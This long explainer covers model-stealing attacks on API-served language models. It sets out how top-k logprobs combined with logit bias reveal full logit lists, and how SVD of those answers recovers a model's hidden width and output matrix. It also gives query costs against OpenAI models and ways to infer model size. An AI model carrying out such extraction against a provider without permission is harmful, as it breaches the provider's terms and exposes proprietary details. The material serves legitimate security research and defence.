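# The output layer of a production language model: why developers protect it and what stealing it enables

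## The last layer of a language model and what an API shows of it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes a customer's prompt and returns the model's answer. Customers of these closed models see the text and, with some providers, a few probabilities, but not the weights.

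In 2024 two research groups showed that those probabilities were enough to work out one part of the weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, computed the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with OpenAI's permission. At the same time Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, described a very similar method and presented it mainly as a way for customers to check what a provider is serving them. The last layer is a single table of numbers, the output matrix W. (Papers also call it the unembedding, projection or softmax matrix, or the head.)

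### From prompt to probabilities

When a customer sends the prompt "The capital of France is", the model splits it into tokens and looks each one up in an input matrix, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A stack of layers then updates these lists, mixing information between positions, until the list at the last position contains the information needed to predict the next token. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, d, also called its width. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, d is 4,096.

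Before the last layer, the model normalizes the list to a fixed length. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, set out the two usual ways of doing this. The simpler one, RMS normalization, divides every entry of the list x by the root mean square of all d entries:

norm(x) = x / √(ε + mean of x²)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After the division, the squares of the entries average almost exactly 1, so they add up to about d, and the list, read as an arrow in d-dimensional space, has a length of about √d. For a width of 4,096 that is 64, whatever the prompt. Layer normalization, the other common choice, subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling them. Either way, only the direction of the arrow still varies, and all the arrows end on one sphere. The model then usually multiplies each entry by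 a learned scale factor, and sometimes adds a learned offset, to produce the hidden state, h. The factors and offsets are the same for every prompt, so they stretch and shift the sphere, but h still always lies on one fixed surface.

The matrix W has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary, and each row holds d numbers. To score a token, the model multiplies the token's row by the hidden state h, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's raw score, or logit, and it is large when the row and h point in similar directions. Doing this for every row gives the list of logits ℓ = Wh.

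Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "banana", with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The model, or the software around it, picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process.

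Softmax discards any constant added to all the logits. Adding 5 to every logit in the example changes them from 2, 1 and 0 to 7, 6 and 5 but gives the same probabilities, so nobody can tell from the probabilities which set of logits produced them. The probabilities stay the same because adding a constant c multiplies every exponential by exp(c), in both the numerator and the denominator, and the factor cancels.

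The loss is smaller than it may look. Many APIs that report probabilities report their logarithms, the logprobs, and a logprob is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token:

log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

In the example the logprobs are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and the gaps between them are exactly the gaps between the logits. Subtracting the average from either set gives the same result: 1, 0, −1. Finlayson and colleagues use this centering step in their 2025 paper to get from logprobs to centered logits. Someone who has all v logprobs for a prompt is therefore missing only one number, the average of the logits, which hardly matters for studying W.

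### What the customer gets to see

An API rarely returns all v logprobs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would have to return 100,000 numbers for every token of text. In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this volume of data is the likely reason for the limit, and that fear of abuse may be another. APIs typically return only the top-k, the logprobs of the k most probable tokens, where k might be 5. Many return no logprobs. In the autumn of 2025, according to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering logprobs, and only for a handful of models.

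Taken alone, a top-5 list would hide almost the whole vocabulary. But several APIs had another option, the logit bias, which lets the customer add a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. People use it to steer or constrain what a model writes. A bias of b multiplies a token's odds against any unbiased token by exp(b), so a large positive bias practically forces the token and a large negative one practically bans it. At the start of 2024 OpenAI's API accepted biases between −100 and 100, on up to 300 tokens per request. Carlini and colleagues write the whole interface as one formula, which in the notation used here is:

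answer = top-k of log softmax(Wh + b)

where b is now the list of biases, zero for every token the customer leaves alone.

If the API for the toy vocabulary reports only the most probable token, a customer cannot see "banana", which is in last place. Adding a bias of 3 to "banana" changes the logits to 2, 1 and 3, and the API now reports "banana" at 66.5%. Because the customer chose the bias, they can correct for it. By moving the bias from token to token, a customer can use the two options together to get this information for the entire vocabulary, a few tokens per request, which neither option was meant to allow. The calculation that recovers W starts from this information.

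### How large the output matrix is

W has v × d entries, and developers of open-weight models publish both figures. The table gives examples. The LLaMA dimensions come from Carlini and colleagues, and those of Llama 3 from Finlayson and colleagues. The dimensions of the smallest model, the research model Pythia-70M, come from *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* by Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026). The last two rows come from the developers' model cards, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026).

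| Model | Vocabulary size (v) | Width (d) | Weights in W | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 50,257 | 512 | 26 million | 37% |
| LLaMA 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131 million | 2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 32,000 | 8,192 | 262 million | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 8,192 | 1.05 billion | 1.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 201,088 | 2,880 | 579 million | 0.5% |
| Kimi K3 | about 160,000 | 7,168 | 1.15 billion | 0.04% |

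W holds more than a third of the parameters in a tiny model but only a small fraction in a large one, because the layers below it grow much faster. The decline is not perfectly steady. Llama 3 70B has the same width as LLaMA 65B and nearly the same total size, but its W is four times as large because Meta quadrupled the vocabulary.

The last two models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the weights. W is always active, so its share of the weights used for each token is larger than its share of the total. In gpt-oss-120b, W is half a percent of the 116.8 billion total weights but about 11% of the 5.1 billion active for each token. In Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, W is about 1% of the 104 billion active ones.

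### When one matrix does two jobs

The input matrix, where the model looks up the tokens of the prompt, has the same shape as W: one list of d numbers per token. Some developers therefore use a single matrix for both purposes, a practice they call weight tying. In a tied model, whoever steals the output matrix has stolen the input matrix too. (More exactly, the published calculation yields W only up to an unknown d × d transformation, and the same uncertainty carries over to the input side.)

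Tying saves v × d weights, and the table shows which models benefit most from that. GPT-2, Google's Gemma and the Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion weights tie their matrices, while the Qwen3 models of 8 billion and more do not. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), tying remains standard in many small and medium models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Lopardo and colleagues list Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the larger models that keep two matrices. OpenAI counts 1.16 billion weights for input and output together in gpt-oss-120b, which is twice the size of W, so that model is untied as well. If closed production models follow the same pattern, the risk that someone who steals the output matrix also gets the input matrix applies mostly to the smaller and cheaper ones, but their developers seldom publish such details.

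Measurements by Lopardo and colleagues suggest that a thief could not guess the input matrix of an untied model very well from its W. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open research model, they fitted the best linear map from the input matrix to the output matrix and compared the two token by token. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.57, even though they had both matrices to fit the map with and a thief would not. They also found that the shared matrix of a tied OLMo-1B resembles the untied model's output matrix (0.72) more than its input matrix (0.53). When they trained a tied model from scratch, about 70% of the early training signal reached the shared matrix from the output side. A tied matrix is, in effect, an output matrix that the model also uses to read tokens. These results come from single training runs, so the direction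 of the differences is more reliable than the exact figures.

### Three kinds of theft

News reports and policy papers use "stealing a model" for quite different acts. The most obvious is taking the weight files, by breaking into a server or bribing someone who has access. The file for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI gives away, is 60.8 GiB, small enough for a cheap portable drive. A thief who copied a closed model's file would have a complete, exact copy of the model and could run it without the developer's knowledge.

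An attacker can compute weights from a model's answers without breaking in, by sending prompts as an ordinary customer, collecting the numbers that come back and solving for the weights that must have produced them. In the setting Carlini and colleagues define, the attacker learns nothing except prompts and answers, not even how long the server took to reply. Earlier researchers had done this to small networks of a simple type, but their methods do not work on production language models. Khilar (2026) points out in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that nobody expects to copy a whole model of many billions of weights this way. The last layer can be copied because its matrix maps a short list of d numbers to a far longer list of v scores, and this difference in size leaves a pattern in the scores.

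One can also imitate a model without copying its weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns to produce outputs like those of a "teacher", but its weights need not resemble the teacher's. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes distillation as a standard way of making a small model perform like a large one, and developers routinely do it with their own models. It becomes theft, or at least a breach of contract, when the teacher belongs to someone who forbids it. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying outputs of GPT-4o to train DeepSeek-V3.

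Security researchers call the two query-based methods "model stealing" and distinguish two goals, accuracy and fidelity. For accuracy, the copy only has to do as well as the original on some kind of task, so a copied image classifier may get different pictures wrong as long as it gets as many right. For fidelity, the copy has to give the same output as the original on every input, even where the original is wrong. Distillation usually aims at accuracy. The attack on the last layer aims at fidelity and recovers the developer's actual weights, up to the transformation mentioned above, but only for that layer.

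That layer is of little use without the rest of the model. W turns a hidden state into scores, but an attacker who has only W has no hidden states to feed it, because the layers that produce them are still on the developer's server. If Kimi K3 were a closed model, an attacker who stole its output matrix would have about one in 2,400 of its weights. Carlini and colleagues themselves saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer.

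OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after hearing of the attack. OpenAI also asked the researchers not to publish the width of its gpt-3.5-turbo models, a single number that is not part of W. Developers usually cite competition and safety as reasons for secrecy, but it is not obvious how either applies to W, a matrix that cannot generate text on its own.

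## How the output matrix can be computed from a model's answers

LLaMA 7B returns 32,000 logits for every prompt, but it computes them all from a hidden state of only 4,096 numbers, so the logits cannot vary freely. Once somebody has collected 4,096 linearly independent answers, every further answer is a linear combination of them. The hidden width d is therefore the largest number of linearly independent answers that can be collected. The same answers also determine the output matrix W, except for an ambiguity that more data cannot remove.

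The argument is easiest to follow if the API returns all v logits for each prompt. No commercial API does this, and Carlini and colleagues use this case only to develop the mathematics. Getting the logits from a real API is a separate problem, discussed below with the experiments on OpenAI's models.

### Why new answers stop adding anything

Take n prompts and write their hidden states side by side as the columns of a matrix H, which then has d rows and n columns. Write the n lists of logits side by side in the same way, as a matrix Q with v rows and n columns. Each column of Q is W times the matching column of H, so

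Q = WH

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. Each column of Q is a sum of multiples of the d columns of W, with the entries of the hidden state as the multipliers. At most d such sums can be independent, so the rank of Q is at most d, however large n is.

The rank equals d if and only if W and H both have rank d. It would be lower if the hidden states for all the prompts lay in a space of fewer than d dimensions, or if some columns of W were linear combinations of others. Carlini and colleagues consider both very unlikely, and they found only one clear exception among the models they tested.

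Researchers knew about this bound long before anyone used it to steal weights. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) treated it as a defect of language models. They argued that a table of a natural language's true next-token probabilities in every context is probably a matrix of very high rank, which a model a few hundred numbers wide cannot match whatever its weights are. They proposed a last layer that averages several softmaxes and has no such limit, but it did not become standard. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) note that current designs differ a great deal in their hidden layers but still end in a single matrix followed by softmax. They also prove that the limit is less severe than it sounds, since even a model with d = 2 can give the most probable token its correct probability. Developers evidently accept this limit, and the rank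 argument applies to their models as long as they do.

The rank argument also applies to logprobs. Converting logits to logprobs subtracts a different constant for each prompt, and Yang and colleagues prove that such shifts change the rank by at most one. Centering each list, as described above, restores the bound of d.

### A model with four tokens

A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two is small enough to check by hand. The table gives its output matrix and the logits it produces for three hidden states.

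| Token | Row of W | Logit for h = (2, 1) | Logit for h = (1, 3) | Logit for h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

An outsider sees only the last three columns, but can check from them that the third answer, (3, −1, 2, 4), is twice the first minus the second. This is because the third hidden state is also twice the first minus the second, and multiplying by W preserves linear combinations.

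If the three lists of four numbers were arbitrary, the third would almost never be a combination of the first two. To match the third answer on tokens 1 and 2, the first answer has to be multiplied by 2 and the second by −1. Those multiples then require the third answer's logits for tokens 3 and 4 to be 2 and 4. If the model had returned 5 for token 4, no combination would have worked, and the outsider would have concluded that the width was at least three. The width here is two, so the answer to any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two answers.

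The outsider could have found this out from three of the four tokens, but not from two, because any three lists of two numbers are related in this way, whatever model produced them. In general, finding the width d requires logits for only d + 1 tokens, which is about 4% of the vocabulary for a model with d = 4,096 and v = 100,000. The width is easier to steal than W, which requires logits for every token.

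### Counting dimensions when the numbers are imprecise

Nobody could spot such relations by eye among thousands of long lists, and in a real model they never hold exactly, because computers round. The standard tool for this situation is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a product of three:

Q = U S Vᵀ

Each column of U is a pattern across the vocabulary, stored as a list of v numbers, and the patterns are at right angles to one another. S contains a singular value for each pattern, which measures how strongly the pattern is present in Q as a whole. V records how much of each pattern goes into each answer. The rank of Q is the number of singular values above zero. For the toy model, the singular values are √45 (about 6.71), √30 (about 5.48) and 0, so the width is two.

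Rounding errors turn the zeros into small positive numbers. To separate these from the values that would be nonzero without rounding, Carlini and colleagues sort the singular values from largest to smallest, divide each by the next, and make the cut where the ratio is largest. Khilar built a toy model of width 64 in which the values drop by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th.

The drop is smaller in a real model but still easy to see. Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, has a width of 2,048. Carlini and colleagues found as many sizable singular values as answers when they used fewer than 2,048 answers, so there was no drop. With more answers, the number of sizable values stayed at 2,048.

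The count can give the right width even when the logits are quite imprecise. When the same group stored the weights of LLaMA 7B with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16, as companies often do to save memory, they recovered the same width from the same number of answers. Khilar added random noise to the toy model's logits and still got 64 every time, even with noise about as large as the logits, although the ratio at the drop fell from about 25,000 to 2.6. The error in the recovered W grew in proportion to the noise, so an outsider with poor data may learn the exact width but only an approximate W. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) obtained both by applying SVD to just the order of the tokens, in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*.

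### From the count to the matrix

The decomposition that gives d also gives W, up to a point. Keep only the d patterns with sizable singular values and multiply each by its singular value. The result, US, is a table with v rows and d columns, the same shape as W. Q equals both WH and USVᵀ, and multiplying both expressions by V on the right gives

US = W(HV) = WG

where G is short for HV, a square matrix with d rows and d columns. For the toy model, US has the rows (3.46, 1.41), (1.73, −2.83), (5.20, −1.41) and (1.73, 4.24). They look nothing like the rows of W. But the third is still the sum of the first two, and the fourth is still the first minus the second, up to rounding.

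If the logits were exact, the decomposition would be unnecessary. The toy model's first two answers, written side by side, form a matrix with the rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). This matrix equals WG, where the columns of G are the first two hidden states. SVD is useful because it combines many more than d answers, which averages out some of the rounding errors.

What the outsider cannot find out is which G separates their matrix from the true one. For any invertible G,

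(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

so a model with output matrix WG and hidden states G⁻¹h produces exactly the same logits as the original. In the toy case, take the matrix made of the first two answers and feed it the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). It returns the three answers in the table, and nothing in them indicates whether the developer trained this matrix or the one with the tidy rows. In real transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, normalization puts the hidden states on a sphere, which W maps to an ellipse-like surface, and fitting that surface narrows G to a rotation (possibly with a reflection). Carlini and colleagues prove that no further questions can settle the rotation, because somebody could rotate the output matrix and adjust the layers below to match without changing a single answer. The published way of fitting the surface is too expensive for large models,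 though, so in practice the outsider is left with an arbitrary invertible G.

Despite this ambiguity, the stolen matrix WG keeps every linear relation between the rows of W, such as "row 3 is row 1 plus row 2", and the output subspace, which is the set of all logit lists the model can produce. It does not keep the lengths of the rows or the angles between them. In the toy model's W, the rows of tokens 1 and 2 are equally long and at right angles. In the matrix made of the first two answers, one of these rows is longer than the other and the angle between them is 45 degrees. Anyone who used WG to judge which tokens the model treats as similar would therefore be misled.

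The missing part is small. G has d² entries and W has v × d, so the unknown share is d/v, or about 13% for LLaMA 7B and 1.4% for gpt-oss-120b, whose vocabulary is far larger relative to its width. An outsider who has only logprobs is missing slightly more. Adding the same d numbers to every row of W shifts all the logits for a prompt by the same amount and leaves the logprobs unchanged, so the average row of W also remains unknown.

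Carlini and colleagues mention a possible way to resolve the ambiguity, which they did not try. Companies often store weights in a format that allows only a few distinct values, and only one of the infinitely many candidates WG should consist entirely of allowed values. Finding that candidate is a type of problem that is intractable in general, though particular cases may be easier.

### Tests on open models

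Anyone can check the calculation directly on an open-weight model by comparing the recovered matrix with the published one. Carlini and colleagues ran it on six such models. To remove the ambiguity, they computed the G that brought the two matrices as close together as possible, then measured the remaining difference as a root mean square over all entries.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W |
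|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

The estimated width was within one of the true width in five of the six cases. The three estimates that were not exact were all too low, as expected, because the rank can be less than d but cannot exceed it.

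For comparison, a randomly initialized matrix differs from the true weights by about 0.02, which is 33 times the largest error in the table and nearly 700 times the smallest. The researchers used the true W to choose G, but that cannot explain agreement this close. For LLaMA 7B, choosing G means adjusting nearly 17 million numbers to get a good match. Because W has 131 million entries, fitting a random matrix of the same shape in this way would reduce the error by only about 7%.

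### The missing dimensions of GPT-2 Small

For GPT-2 Small, the calculation gave a width of 757, 11 less than the nominal 768. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues recorded the model's final hidden states for 10,000 prompts and found that, at its default precision, the states varied in only 757 directions. When they repeated the computation with 64-bit numbers, the states varied in all 768 directions, but the last dozen or so were much weaker than the others. The calculation had found the model's effective width, the number of directions strong enough to stand out from rounding errors. Khilar deliberately produced the same outcome by confining a toy model's hidden states to fewer dimensions than its nominal width.

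GPT-2 Small uses the 11 directions. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied SVD to the model's output matrix and found that the singular values fall almost to zero at about the 755th. They also identified a few neurons in the last layer before W that write almost exclusively into these weak directions. Such a neuron has hardly any direct effect on the logits. If the list of numbers is pictured as an arrow, the neuron makes the arrow longer, and normalization then scales the whole arrow back to its fixed length. This shrinks everything else in the list, and with it the gaps between the logits, so the model becomes less confident but its top-ranked token stays the same.

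Weak directions can also affect which token the model ranks highest. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took the 5% of directions that W amplifies least in each of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, and replaced that part of the hidden state with its average over many texts. Compared with random changes of the same length, this changed the logits less but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a model may give "cup" and "glass" similar logits. Raising both logits equally, even by a lot, doesn't affect the choice between them, but a small change in the gap can reverse it, and the weakest directions account for a large share of such gaps. The effect varied widely across texts, and a tenth of them accounted for most of the extra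 prediction error.

Xu did not test GPT-2 Small, and the 5% band covers more than that model's 11 missing directions, which are 1.4% of its total. Still, the two studies give good reason to treat a recovered width as a lower bound on the nominal width, and to expect that a copy of W without its faintest directions would sometimes produce the wrong word.

### The experiments on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct whole lists of logits from the top-5 logprobs that OpenAI's API returned, using the logit bias to raise low-ranked tokens into the top five, as with "banana" above. In each query, one of the five reported tokens is left unbiased for comparison and the other four each yield a logit, so the method needs a quarter of a query per logit. The reconstructed logits agreed with the true ones to 23 bits on average. Without any logprobs, the best method the group found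 needed 3.7 queries per logit and reached 18 bits.

They applied the method to five models that were on sale on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not measured |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not measured |
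| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not measured |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, including the two that the researchers agreed not to publish. (Finlayson and colleagues, in a separate paper, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.) For ada and babbage, the researchers recovered the complete output matrix up to G, with errors of no more than about 7 in 10,000, and then deleted the data. According to one sentence in their paper, the full extraction worked on all five models, but the results table marks it as not carried out on the last three, "to preserve security of the weights", and gives only projected costs for them.

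The researchers report using fewer than 20 million queries on ada, which is consistent with collecting four logits per query. If ada has the same 50,257-token vocabulary as GPT-2, then 1,024 complete answers contain about 51 million logits, which take about 13 million queries to collect. The gpt-3.5 models have about twice as many tokens in their vocabulary, and the chat format adds several tokens to every request, which the customer also pays for.

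The $2,000 and $8,000 figures are extrapolations, but Finlayson and colleagues made an independent estimate in a 2024 paper. They estimated that collecting enough answers to determine the output subspace of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, which is equivalent to recovering W up to G, would cost $512 if the API always gave the same answer to the same request. OpenAI's API instead seemed to return one of several slightly different versions of each answer at random, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. With four such versions, the estimate rose to $2,724. Both groups thus put the cost in the hundreds or thousands of dollars, which is small for a company and affordable for an individual.

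The answers from ada and babbage also indicated that both models use layer normalization rather than RMS normalization. Layer normalization includes a subtraction that removes one dimension from the hidden states, and a learned offset then restores it. RMS normalization has no such subtraction. Carlini and colleagues subtracted the average answer from all the answers, which cancels the offset, and counted the dimensions again. The count should fall by one for a model with layer normalization and stay the same for one with RMS normalization, as it did in their tests on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. It fell by one for both ada and babbage, which is consistent with the GPT-3 series reusing most of GPT-2's design. To check for false positives, they also tested Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model that combines RMS normalization with offsets, and its count did not change. They thought of this test only after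 deleting the gpt-3.5 data.

These results date from early 2024 and concern models that customers can no longer use. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut down ada and babbage on 4 January 2024 and scheduled the other three for retirement on 28 September 2026. By November 2026, those three were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI and Google have also changed the API options that made the reconstruction cheap, so the 2024 prices in the table do not apply to the models now on sale.

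## What the hidden dimension reveals about a model's size and cost

OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold the hidden dimensions of only the two gpt-3.5 models, because it had already deprecated the other three. Nobody can copy a model from its hidden dimension, but anyone who knows it can estimate the number of weights, because most of a language model's weights are in matrices whose sides equal the hidden dimension or a multiple of it. They can then use the number of weights to estimate roughly what each answer costs the provider.

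### From width to number of weights

A standard transformer layer has two parts. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, uses four matrices of d × d weights. The feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, stretches the list of d numbers to 4d and then shrinks it again, and each of these steps takes 4d² weights. That makes 12d² per layer. For a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, this gives

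weights ≈ 12 × layers × d²

LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so the rule gives 12 × 32 × 4,096², or 6.44 billion. The input and output matrices, which the rule leaves out, add 131 million each and bring the total to 6.70 billion. The true figure is 6.74 billion. (LLaMA's feed-forward part has three matrices instead of two, but Meta made them narrower, and together they still hold about 8d² weights.)

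Estimating a model's size from its hidden dimension also requires the number of layers, which does not affect the rank of the outputs. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier research in which an attacker on the same server as the model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers, but an API customer has no such access. A rival therefore has to guess the depth from other developers' models. LLaMA 7B and the largest GPT-3 have one layer for every 128 units of width, and LLaMA 65B has one for every 102. If the ratio were always 128, the rule of 12d² weights per layer would give a total of 12d³/128, and a model twice as wide would have eight times as many weights. The ratio is less consistent among small models. OpenAI gave 24 layers to each of the GPT-3 versions with widths of 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048.

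Because the estimate grows with the cube of the width, a width that is 10% too high makes the model look 33% too large.

### The width of gpt-3.5-turbo

In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from the 0125 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which they took as an upper limit on the hidden dimension. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers have traditionally chosen powers of two and faulty data could explain the excess.

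Faulty answers, perhaps caused by a bug, raise the count because a list with wrong numbers in it is almost never a combination of the correct lists. Each faulty answer adds a dimension if its errors are unrelated to those of the others. Finlayson and colleagues point out that 504 corrupted answers, about one in twelve, would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. Faulty answers cannot lower the count, since adding columns to a matrix never lowers its rank.

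A width of 4,608, or 2⁹ × 9, looks at least as likely as the guess of 4,096. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a commentary on the work, gives it about even odds. Nvidia's A100 chip divides a matrix multiplication among 108 processing units, and because 108 is also divisible by 9, a matrix of that width splits evenly among them. A width of 4,608 lies within the range where the drop occurred, so explaining the drop requires assuming few corrupted answers or none. OpenAI has also used widths that aren't powers of two, such as 1,536 for babbage-002 and 2,880 for gpt-oss-120b.

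The choice of width changes the size estimate considerably. At one layer per 128 units of width, a width of 4,096 gives 32 layers and 6.4 billion weights, while 4,608 gives 36 layers and 9.2 billion. Finlayson and colleagues estimated about 7 billion because most known transformers of width 4,096 have about that many, and unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse. Their estimate counts only the weights active for each token, and they warned that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts.

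Carlini and colleagues withheld the exact widths of two other versions, instruct and 1106, and OpenAI does not appear to have published either width since. Publishing them would reveal the width of the 0125 version only if OpenAI had kept the same width across versions, and Finlayson and colleagues thought it quite possible that the model had changed over time.

### Why the rule fails for mixtures of experts

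Most of the largest open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many small feed-forward networks (the experts) instead of one large one. Developers publish the dimensions of these models, so it is easy to check how wrong a rival's estimate would be if it relied on the rule. The last three columns of the table are in billions of weights.

| Model | Width | Layers | Rule | Active | Total |
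|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 80 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 36 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 116.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 61 | 37.6 | 37 | 671 |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 61 | 37.6 | 32 | about 1,000 |

For DeepSeek-V3 the rule comes within 2% of the active weights because each token uses nine experts per layer, which together hold about as many weights as one ordinary feed-forward part. Kimi K2 has the same width, depth and number of active experts, but Moonshot AI gave it half as many attention heads. Its attention matrices are therefore smaller, and the rule overestimates its active weights by 18%. In gpt-oss-120b the four active experts together hold 12d² weights per layer instead of 8d². The rule gives only 70% of the active weights, partly for this reason and partly because it leaves out W, which is large for a model of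 this width.

The rule underestimates the total parameter count of the three mixtures of experts, giving between 3% and 6% of the true figure. The total depends mainly on how many experts the developer puts in each layer, and adding experts changes neither the length of the hidden state nor the shape of W. Kimi K2 is about 50% larger than DeepSeek-V3 because it has 384 experts per layer rather than 256, but a rival who measured the hidden dimension of each would get the same number.

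Moonshot AI also kept the width at 7,168 for Kimi K3, but that model has 104 billion active weights and 2.8 trillion in total. Under the rule, a model of this width would need about 169 layers to reach 104 billion weights. Across the three models with this width, the active weights differ by a factor of more than three and the totals by a factor of more than four. A rival who knows that a new closed model has a width of 7,168 can tell that it is large, but not much more about its size.

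### What a competitor can do with the size

Active and total weights affect the provider's costs differently. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. That is about 10 billion operations for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 234 billion for a dense model of the same total size. But the provider's chips have to hold all the weights in memory, because any token may use any expert. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) suggests that providers may hide the number of weights because outsiders could use it to check what a model costs to run.

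Suppose a chip that rents for $3 an hour produces 1,000 tokens a second for all its customers combined. A million tokens then cost the provider 83 cents in hardware, and a price of $10 is twelve times that cost. If the model is twice as large and the chip produces only 500 tokens a second, the cost is $1.67 and the price is six times as high. A company that wants to undercut the provider needs to know which estimate is closer, and it can't tell from the price list alone.

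Knowing a model's size also helps a competitor understand why it performs well. Nikolić points out that without it, nobody can tell whether a lead comes from better algorithms, better training data or simply more weights. A small model that matches a large one suggests that its developer has found a better way to train. A change in size between versions can also reveal a developer's choices. OpenAI replaced babbage with babbage-002, which is three quarters as wide. If both have 24 layers, the newer model's layers hold 44% fewer weights, so OpenAI had apparently decided that a smaller model would be good enough.

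### Estimates from price and speed

Outsiders were estimating the sizes of closed models before anyone could measure their hidden dimensions, and most of their methods need only public information or ordinary text answers. The most obvious way to estimate size is from benchmark scores, but the relationship between score and size changes quickly. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that open-weight models of a given size gained about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. As a result, a score that indicated a large model in 2024 may come from a much smaller one in 2026.

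*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated GPT-4o's size from its price and speed. At the end of 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55 tokens a second for $30. Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could serve scaled-down versions of GPT-4, and concluded that GPT-4o had about an eighth as many weights as GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion weights, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed, GPT-4o had about 200 billion, though this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

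This calculation has to assume a markup, so a competitor cannot use it to find the actual markup, even though finding it is one of the main reasons for wanting to know the model's size. Falling prices are also weak evidence that models are shrinking. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, which they attribute to economic forces and better hardware as well as more efficient algorithms.

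### Estimates from what a model remembers

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can give the year an obscure museum opened only if it has stored that fact in its weights. The number of weights limits how many such facts it can store. Li wrote 1,400 questions of this type, in seven grades of obscurity, and calibrated the scores on 93 open-weight models. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. In mixtures of experts, the scores followed the total number of weights more closely than the active number, so this method estimates the total, which the hidden dimension does not reveal.

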